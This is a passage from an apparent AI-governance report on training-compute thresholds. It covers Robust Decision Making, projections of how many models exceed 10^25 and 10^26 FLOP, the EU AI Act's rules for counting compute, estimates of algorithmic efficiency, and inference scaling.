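The figure of 2.7 percent is calculated as if a given percentage error were equally serious in C, g and u, but the earlier ranges allowed C to be wrong by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, u by a factor of 2 and g by only 1.5. Ben-Haim's method can account for such differences with an "envelope", which permits larger errors in the parts of a load that an engineer knows are more uncertain. In the example, the analyst could let each estimate move the same fraction of the way towards the harmful end of its range, on a logarithmic scale. The radius then becomes 4 percent of that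 distance, which allows an error of 4.7 percent in C but only 1.6 percent in g. Neither scale is the correct one, and the choice between them could change how two regimes rank.

An analyst who tests a fixed set of cases instead of using a radius has to choose the set, which is no easier. Sniedovich wants the set to represent the whole region of uncertainty, but also cites a warning from the robust optimization literature that very wide ranges lead to overly pessimistic strategies. The ranges in the last section seemed moderate, yet any regime with a review period longer than about three and a half months would fail under their worst case of 0.30 years.

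These objections bear more on how to report a radius than on whether it is useful. Sniedovich accepts that a test around an estimate can be informative, but he objects to presenting it as a treatment of severe uncertainty. He suggests the wording "robustness in the neighbourhood of" the estimate and advises repeating the analysis at other estimates. Comparing the radius with errors of known size also helps. By Heim and Koessler's figures, improvements after training are worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. That is far larger than a radius of 2.7 percent or even 4 percent, so changing the scale would not make this regime robust. A large radius would be weaker evidence, because the true values could still lie outside it.

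### Robust Decision Making

Another response to severe uncertainty is to test policies in many futures spread over the whole range, without treating any one future as the starting point. Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, does this for problems of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on a model or on the probabilities. Analysts simulate one or more proposed policies in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures. They then look for the conditions that distinguish the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds, a step called scenario discovery. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

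In an early application, described in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology and a combination of the two. They simulated an economy of many different energy users, fixing the well-known quantities, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, and giving the others ranges. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative ones. They then narrowed the uncertain parameters to the five that mattered most for the decision and calculated each policy's regret in each future.

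The combined policy could do better than the tax alone when energy users had different preferences and either the new technologies became much cheaper with scale or users learned about them by adopting them. The procedure ended with a search through the full range for counterexamples. The result is more useful than a plain recommendation because people who disagree about the economy can see which of their disagreements affect the choice.

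The threshold example can illustrate scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a short description of the combinations that fail. Suppose again that each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. About 46 percent of the combinations then fail the two-year standard. Of the combinations in which C is below 10^27, 74 percent fail, and these account for 81 percent of all failures. Adding the condition that g is above 2.5 raises the share of matching combinations that fail to 86 percent, but lowers the share of all failures covered to 68 percent. Analysts have to trade these two figures off against each other and against the length of the description.

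The legislature could lower the threshold, or tell the authority which early signs of the capability should trigger a revision before the two years are up. The analysts would then test the new rule against the futures again, since each change may introduce a different way for the regime to fail.

The method still needs a rule for deciding which policy is best. Its advocates generally recommend robust satisficing, choosing a policy that performs acceptably in a wide range of futures over one that performs best in the most likely one. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad find the motive plausible, because a policy that looks best under someone's best guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. But they see no record of success to support the rule. The methods are young and the policies in question take decades to show results, so for now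 the case for the rule has to rest on theory.

One theoretical problem is that the rule may depend on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. An analyst who says that a policy works in "more" futures than another has to measure how many futures there are of each kind, and counting them equally looks very much like assigning them equal probabilities. The 46 percent above, for example, depends on the assumption that C is as likely to lie between 3.2 × 10^26 and 10^27 as between 10^27 and 3.2 × 10^27. If C were equally likely to take any FLOP value in the range, and the other inputs stayed the same, the share of failures would fall to about 27 percent. The evidence in the example does not favour either assumption.

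Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply for analysts who compare policies across many sets of probabilities instead of many futures. If no single set is the true one, then counting the sets does not amount to assigning probabilities to them. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it does not help with futures, since exactly one future will happen. The objection that counting futures amounts to assigning them probabilities seems right to me for rankings, but it applies less to scenario discovery.

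 The line between success and failure in the example stays in the same place however the analyst spreads the values of C.

Mogensen and Thorstad also use an analogy to elections to explain why analysts should count the futures in which a policy is acceptable rather than those in which it is the best. Suppose that 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of tax and subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two similar mixes, the majority may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40 percent. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this. Counting the futures in which a policy is acceptable has the same advantage, which matters because analysts can divide any policy into as many variants as they like.

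The advantage disappears if "acceptable" means low regret, as it usually does in Robust Decision Making, because regret depends on which other options are available. For example, the earlier table could include a fourth option, a licence requirement for large training runs that costs $90 million if the capability arrives early and $70 million in the other two cases. The highest regret of the 10^26 threshold would then rise from $10 million to $70 million, and that of the 10^25 threshold from $48 million to $60 million. The licence would have a highest regret of $68 million. Minimax regret would now select the 10^25 threshold, even though the cost estimates for both thresholds are unchanged and the licence is not selected.

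Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit. With a limit of $50 million, the 10^26 threshold is acceptable in two of the three cases, and every other option is acceptable in at most one. This holds whether or not the licence is an option. They also think a fixed limit suits catastrophes better, because an uninhabitable planet is a catastrophe even when no policy could have prevented it, and regret is therefore zero.

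A fixed limit can still permit a policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the rule as a minimum requirement and choosing among the remaining policies on other grounds. They reach no final verdict, partly because other voting methods might be a better model than approval voting.

### Use in AI governance

Robust Decision Making has long been used in climate and water planning, but in AI governance it has mostly only been proposed. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes the general case that prediction-based policy analysis can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in a period of rapid change. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers and explains how simulation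 could help them find robust policies. Other proponents have suggested an open-source model of AI development that policy institutes could adapt to test their own plans.

No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure, from simulating futures to revising the rule, to an actual AI rule. Of the studies discussed so far, the simulations by Yuan and colleagues and by Sahoo come closest, but neither included a search for the conditions under which the preferred policy fails.

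Testing a rule as simple as a compute threshold takes little computing power, since a laptop can run the worked example millions of times. Agreeing on what the model should contain is harder. Climate analysts could build on decades of shared economic and physical models, while AI researchers still disagree about whether training compute will continue to determine what an AI system can do. A shared model would also be risky, because if several institutes tested their proposals with it, they would all miss whatever it left out.

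## Which models a compute threshold captures

The number of models above a threshold determines how much work a reporting regime creates for the authority and for companies. It is also one of the few quantities in AI governance that researchers have projected with a full simulation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it estimates 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals. When the study came out in April 2025, about 30 models exceeded the lower threshold and two exceeded the higher one.

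### How the projection works

The data come from a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research organization. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, historically significant or the best of its time at some task. About 450 entries include an estimate of training compute. Kumar and Manning used the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the database lags some months behind releases.

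Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute used for AI, including the compute for running finished models. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, expected the total to grow only 3.4-fold a year, with the computing capacity suitable for AI growing 2.25-fold and the share of it used for AI growing 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight as the historical one, which yields growth of about 4.1-fold a year, and added random variation.

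The second step sets aside 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, for training models that developers release. The rest goes to research experiments and to running models.

The third step divides the training compute among models of different sizes, measured by training compute. It needs two parameters. One is the share of the year's training compute that goes into the largest run. GPT-3 took 46 percent in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15 percent in 2022. For 2025 to 2028 the simulation draws the share from a range of 5 to 50 percent, with low values more likely, because Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale.

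The other parameter, k, describes how strongly compute concentrates in large models. If the year's largest run has size M, models of size m or smaller receive a fraction (m/M)^k of the compute. Past values of k lay between about 0.9 and 1.1, and the simulation draws from that range. With k = 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest run receive 90 percent of the compute, and models in the next order of magnitude down receive 9 percent.

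The simulation then draws models of random size within each order of magnitude until the compute for that order runs out, and counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. The table shows the medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
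| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The median estimates are 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The hypothetical office in the first section, which can handle 40 a year, would reach its limit in 2027.

The legal count will differ from these figures. Some of the models will be available only in China, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. On the other hand, the projection leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and they may have duties of their own.

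### Why the largest run matters so much

With k = 1, the allocation rule reduces to a short formula. Let S be the year's training compute. Every slice of the size range then receives the same compute per unit of width, S/M, and a slice at size m contains that compute divided by m. Adding up the slices from the threshold T to the largest run M gives the number of new models above the threshold in that year:

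n = (S/M) × ln(M/T) = ln(M/T)/s,

where s = M/S is the largest run's share. The median value of s in the simulation is about 0.16. With this and the study's other central values, the formula gives 20, 29, 36 and 45 new models above 10^25 FLOP for the years 2025 to 2028, slightly fewer than the simulation.

Total compute S affects the yearly count n only through the logarithm. If S grows 4.1-fold and the share s stays the same, the largest run M also grows 4.1-fold, and n rises by ln(4.1)/0.16, or about nine models, regardless of its previous value. This is why Kumar and Manning found that the cumulative total accelerates but grows more slowly than an exponential. Because s divides the whole expression, halving it nearly doubles n, provided M is far above the threshold.

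In Kumar and Manning's example, total training compute is 10^30 FLOP. If the largest run uses half of it, the rest is enough for about five average-sized models in each order of magnitude below that run. If the largest run uses 5 percent, the rest is enough for about 56 in each.

A small share can also lower the count, because it makes the largest run smaller. According to the formula, this happens when the largest run is less than 2.7 times the threshold. The study's appendices show both effects. When Kumar and Manning drew the share uniformly from 5 to 50 percent, which makes large shares more common, the 2028 median fell from 165 to 137 for 10^25 but rose from three to four for 10^28.

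The next table collects the tests from the appendices, each of which changed one parameter.

| Change to the simulation | Above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2028 | Above 10^26 FLOP, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Largest run's share drawn evenly from 5 to 50 percent | 137 (88–287) | 68 (39–142) |
| Total compute grows about 3.7-fold a year | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
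| Total compute grows about 4.4-fold a year | 178 (106–305) | 87 (50–152) |
| Total compute grows about 4.9-fold a year | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
| 70 to 90 percent of compute goes to training | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 (205–637) | 113 (63–196) |

The high training share comes from GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI, and it fits past data poorly. With this share, the simulation produces 46 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, while Epoch AI had found 24 by then. Kumar and Manning suspect that the GATE figure includes compute for experiments.

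The change in k has the largest effect, and it is plausible because the database leaves out many smaller models, so compute may be less concentrated at the top than it appears. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that probably exceed 10^23 FLOP, of which only 84 are notable and have a compute estimate. In 2025, 10^23 FLOP was about three orders of magnitude below the largest training runs. On Kumar and Manning's central values, the European threshold will be about as far below the largest runs by 2028. They accept that their medians are probably too low because of the missing models, so 165 is better read as a cautious estimate than as the most likely number. The omission affects the American threshold less because that threshold is closer to the frontier.

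### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also studied frontier-connected thresholds, which move with the largest training run to date. A regulator might, for example, cover every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model. This margin of one order of magnitude would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The median would fall to 6 to 8 with a margin of half an order of magnitude and rise to 20 to 24 with one and a half orders.

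The formula explains why these numbers hardly change. For a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run, M/T is always 10, so n = ln(10)/s, or about 15 when s is 0.16. Total compute drops out, so errors in its growth rate don't affect n. Only the share s does, and the simulation draws it from the same range every year. The median is therefore stable because the simulation assumes that the market will stay about equally concentrated.

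The count for a single year can still vary a lot. In the database, the number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run was 7 for 2020, 19 for 2021, 16 for 2022 and 11 for 2023. The study's 90 percent intervals for 2025 to 2028 range from 6 to 35.

A regulator also has to know the size of the largest run. If it overestimates that size by a factor of two, the threshold doubles and captures about four fewer models a year (ln(2)/0.16). Such errors are likely because estimates for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain and open to revision, as Poleg's *Frontier training compute* notes about a chart based on Epoch AI's data.

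### How well the projections fit the record

Kumar and Manning checked their simulation against data from 2020 to 2023. They compared its results with 24 observed model counts, one for each of three fixed and three frontier-connected thresholds in each year, and all 24 fell within the 90 percent intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will hold, but it is weaker than that because they had used the same years to set the parameters. In four of the 24 cases, there were no models to count and the simulation produced none. Some of the other intervals were wide, such as 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2023, when the observed number was 54.

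Data from after 2023 are a fairer test. The simulation's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the observed 24, although Kumar and Manning had fixed that year's largest run at its actual size. By mid-April 2025 the observed number was 30. At the pace of those three and a half months, it would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, which is also the study's median. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP would have grown from two to seven, again matching the median. But a yearly rate estimated from a few months of data is uncertain, particularly when it is based on two models.

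The observed numbers are partly estimates. Epoch AI looked for large models from lesser-known developers by searching benchmark results and leaderboards for scores as high as those of models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. There appears to be no reliable count for 2026. Recent models are harder to classify because leading developers publish fewer details about training than they used to.

The assumed growth rate is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If installed capacity grows at the same rate, and the share used for AI grows 1.5-fold a year as Dean assumed, the total compute used for AI grows 3.75-fold a year. That is somewhat below the study's 4.1 and would lower the 2028 median count for the 10^25 threshold to about 150. Spending suggests slightly faster growth.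 According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is increasing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar buys more computation every year.

Epoch AI's own projection, published a month after Kumar and Manning's, starts instead with the largest training run, whose compute it estimates from the cost of the computing cluster, the performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models will appear each year and how many of them will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and draws their sizes from the historical distribution. The table gives the results of its three scenarios and the inputs that differ between them.

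| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Number of these near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median projections of how many models will exceed the threshold are close for the start of 2027, at about 30 for Epoch AI and 24 for Kumar and Manning. A year later they are about 80 and 47, and Epoch AI's median is almost as high as Kumar and Manning's 95th percentile. The gap widens partly because Epoch AI assumes that compute for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, while Kumar and Manning assume 4.1-fold growth in total compute and reduce the share for training in 2027. Epoch AI's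 definition would be expected to give the lower count, since it treats a base model and all versions developed from it by further training as one model.

Both projections extrapolate from the same database, so their near-term agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they used separate data. Epoch AI ran a stricter test of its method, using only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. The predictions for four thresholds were off by five models on average, or by 8.5 with data up to 2019. The test used a simplified version of the method that extrapolates the average trend in training compute without deriving it from hardware investment and the distribution of compute, so it did not cover the assumptions about those two inputs.

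The aggressive scenario also looks doubtful because training its models in 2030 would take about 700 gigawatts of power, while Epoch AI expects all AI data centres together to have about 100. The two projections largely agree on the inputs that matter most. In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, these were the number of models and the distribution of compute among them, which mattered more than investment and much more than hardware efficiency or training time.

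### Two ways of counting

A projection treats each model's compute as known, but a developer near the threshold has to work it out. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compare two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization.

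Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 20 to 60 percent for language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the method to an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 percent utilization, training takes about 10^23 FLOP.

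This method works for any training technique, but only on hardware whose records the developer can see. The developer also needs the right peak speed for the chip. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong figure roughly doubles or halves the result. When two processes share a chip, the developer cannot tell from the records how much computation each one did.

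The parameter-based method is the formula from the first section, 6 × N × D. A developer can apply it before training, and the simplification reduces accuracy only slightly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than a detailed calculation that includes the extra work for long texts. But outsiders can check the result only if they know the model's design and the amount of training data, which developers often treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, mainly for this reason and because it is simple.

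Across 23 models with enough published information for both methods, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers report both results and that the regulator use the geometric mean. When the two results differ by a factor of 1.4, this mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each. In their annex, they recommend the harmonic mean instead, which in this case is about 1 percent lower.

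### What to include

Choices about what to count can change the total far more than the choice of method. A recital of the AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model), but leaves the details open. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The European Commission adopted a broader rule, under which developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Both exclude failed experiments, but they differ on several other items.

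| Item | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that other models could also use | Not counted | Counted, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers | Counted only if the two models train each other | Not counted |
| Assembling a model from several existing ones | Shared training counted once when weights are merged; only the largest component counted when the parts become "experts" in a new model | Training of all the combined weights counted |
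| Minor techniques | No detailed tracking below 20 percent of the total | No such exemption |

How much this matters depends on the training method. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so leaving out the self-play would understate the total several hundredfold. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the moves depended on the state of the system at the time. By contrast, Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in its original training and only about 5 × 10^20 in one later stage, which used comparisons between better and worse answers. Including that stage doesn't affect whether the model meets the threshold.

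The Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, so its effect depends on how much of the training data is synthetic. Suppose a model generates training data for another of the same size, and the developer keeps one sample in ten, as in an example from the guidelines. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so each token kept takes 20, compared with six for training on it. The rule would raise total compute by a third if a tenth of all training tokens came from this process, and would more than quadruple it if all of them did.

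Under the exception for public data, a developer could reduce its compute total by publishing the data. A developer who buys private synthetic data may not know how much compute went into generating it, because the seller may not disclose the amount. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, partly to avoid treating in-house and purchased data differently, but they acknowledge that the recital suggests counting it.

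The rules for assembled models affect whether a laboratory could evade the threshold by combining several models that are each below it, as in the red-teaming exercise. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined as the experts of a new model. The new model's compute is 10^25 FLOP if only the largest expert counts and 10^26 if all of them do. They prefer counting only the largest as the more practical default, and concede that developers could use this method to hide compute, although they see no sign of this so far. As written, the Commission's rule closes this gap.

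A separate rule covers companies that modify another company's model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines indicate that such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that uses 30 percent would normally not become a provider.

### A margin of 30 percent

The European Commission lets providers choose how they estimate compute, as long as they judge the true figure to be within 30 percent of the one they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that reports 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25. The average gap between the two methods is larger than this margin, though developers with complete records can probably estimate more accurately than the outsiders who compiled the 23 comparisons.

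In the worked example from the earlier sections, the margin corresponds to values of u between 0.7 and 1.3, well inside the assumed range of 0.5 to 2. That margin is still too wide for the regime with a review every two years, which could tolerate an error of only 11 percent in u if the other estimates were right. If u is 1.3, the threshold stops working after 1.86 years, about seven weeks before the review.

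Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 allow a rough estimate of how many models such errors could affect. They put 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26, which leaves 53 in between. For a threshold T, a model's status is in doubt if its reported compute lies between T/1.3 and T/0.7, which is a span of 0.27 orders of magnitude. If the 53 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a threshold well inside this range would leave about 14 of them in doubt. About six would have reported figures below the threshold and might wrongly escape the duties, while the other eight would have figures above it and might wrongly be subject to them.

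The even spread is doubtful, however. The 53 models come from several years, and with k close to 1 the simulation spreads each year's models almost evenly below that year's largest run. The largest run before 2025 was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 23 models from that period all lie in the lower part of the range. If they are spread evenly up to that point and the other 30 are spread evenly over the whole range, a threshold of 2 × 10^25 leaves about 17 models in doubt and one of 7 × 10^25 leaves about eight. The total of 53 is also uncertain, since the interval for models above 10^25 alone runs from 51 to 119. If developers plan training runs to stay just below a threshold, as some may, more models will be close enough to it that a 30 percent error decides whether the rule applies.

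## How well training compute tracks capability

Even if every developer counted its training compute exactly, a compute threshold would be useful only if models above it are more dangerous than those below it. Heim and Koessler break this assumption into three links. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to pose more risk. None of the links is exact. Some abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

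Among models built in the same way, capability follows compute fairly closely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the time horizons of models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same text as the smaller ones. The evidence is thin, since there are only 30 data points from two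 families and the Qwen time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores.

A regulator has to compare models from different developers and years, whose methods differ. The worked example represents this difference with a single number, the efficiency rate g, for which the best estimate was 3. Several recent estimates are much higher.

### How researchers estimate the efficiency rate

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such a result depends on the level of performance the researcher picks. Older designs can reach an easy level with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But those designs might need almost unlimited compute to reach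 a hard level, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly everything.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula for the loss instead:

L = E + A/(N × e^(pt))^α + B/(D × e^(qt))^β.

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the time in years since a reference date. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The terms e^(pt) and e^(qt) represent better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more data. A year later, the developer can reach the same loss with e^p times fewer parameters and e^q times fewer tokens. Since compute is about 6ND, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(p+q). This factor was estimated at about 3 from data covering 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers pre-training, the main training run on large amounts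 of text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason step by step.

A formula like this assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author has built such a model, calls this assumption "clearly false". It cites an argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

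The next estimate relies on benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. They then used the relation

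capability = a × ln(X) + b,

where X is training compute, a is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/a). Three Llama families of four models each gave an average a of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

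Much of the uncertainty comes from a, which reflects how much models gain from additional compute. The original Llama family gives a rate of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. The Llama 3.1 rate is higher because its models gained less from additional compute, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

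*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, gives the highest estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The post takes about a dozen levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. The median rate of decline across the levels is a factor of 16 a year, and an average using the author's own weights is about 60.

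Lines fitted to so few models are noisy, and those for single capability levels give anything from 2 to about 30,000 a year. At the level that gives 30,000, xAI's Grok 3 came first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, although algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the line still gives more than 3,000. The method also tends to select underestimates, because it uses the lowest compute figure at each level. Wrong database entries for a couple of models pushed an early version of the result to 200.

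A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were responsible for the high figures. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain, namely that developers of newer models may have trained more deliberately for benchmarks and that test questions may have leaked into the training data. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to reach one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, while warning that this measure overstates real progress.

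Lower estimates also have some support. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three other figures between roughly 3 and 4. But one of these is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another comes from the falling price of running models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Which rate a threshold depends on

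Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Developers who are catching up already know that the goal is achievable, and they can use the leading model's answers as training data. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on such answers. MIRI's author objects that developers will normally use existing models to build new ones, so an estimate of catch-up progress should include models built this way.

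The rates of frontier and catch-up progress both matter for a compute threshold, but at different times. Until somebody has built a model with the feared capability, developers have no such model to copy, so frontier progress determines whether the first one falls below the threshold. Catch-up progress then determines how soon other developers can match it without having to report. By then, the authority may have the first developer's report and know what to look for.

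The table applies the estimates to the worked example, in which the capability today needs ten times as much training compute as the threshold. It includes one author's best guess of 10, from Epoch AI's newsletter, and a MIRI author's overall judgement of 20. Both have 80 percent ranges, while the first two rows have 95 percent intervals.

| Source | Efficiency rate | Years the threshold works | Range for the rate | Years across that range |
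|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 2.10 | 1.5 to 64 | 5.68 to 0.55 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.29 | 1 to 50 | no limit to 0.59 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 | 1.00 | 2 to 50 | 3.32 to 0.59 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.83 | none given | |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.56 | none given | |
| MIRI, author's judgement | 20 | 0.77 | 2 to 200 | 3.32 to 0.43 |

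This disagreement is far larger than the regime with a review every two years could tolerate. The estimate of 6 is 100 percent above 3, and that regime could tolerate a rate only 5.4 percent above 3. The disagreement also changes the earlier ranking of assumptions, which put the compute the capability needs today ahead of the efficiency rate, g. That ranking allowed g to vary only from 2 to 4.5. With a range of 2 to 50, g's score rises from 0.74 to 2.93, and it ranks first by a wide margin.

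There may also be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments comparing a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same loss at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. This is a long extrapolation, but if savings do grow with scale, a rate measured on small models is a poor guide to models near 10^26 FLOP. In that case, part of the measured progress would also come from using more compute with existing methods, and would slow down if training runs stopped growing.

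The newsletter's other main explanation is better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and material written to teach specific skills, much of it generated by other models. If better data accounts for most of the savings, they could continue even without larger training runs.

### Capability from outside the training run

The efficiency rate describes how much compute a developer needs to train a capable model. A model can also become more capable after the training that counts toward the threshold, or acquire abilities produced with another developer's compute.

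Inference scaling means spending more computation on each answer, for example by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that it could break training-compute thresholds. He cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training, and offers a rule of thumb:

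effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might therefore perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. In the worked example, a model just under the threshold has about a tenth of the training compute needed for the feared capability. By Ord's rule, it could close that gap with about 27 times the usual inference (10^(1/0.7)). The threshold would then be ineffective from the day it was introduced, however fast efficiency improved.

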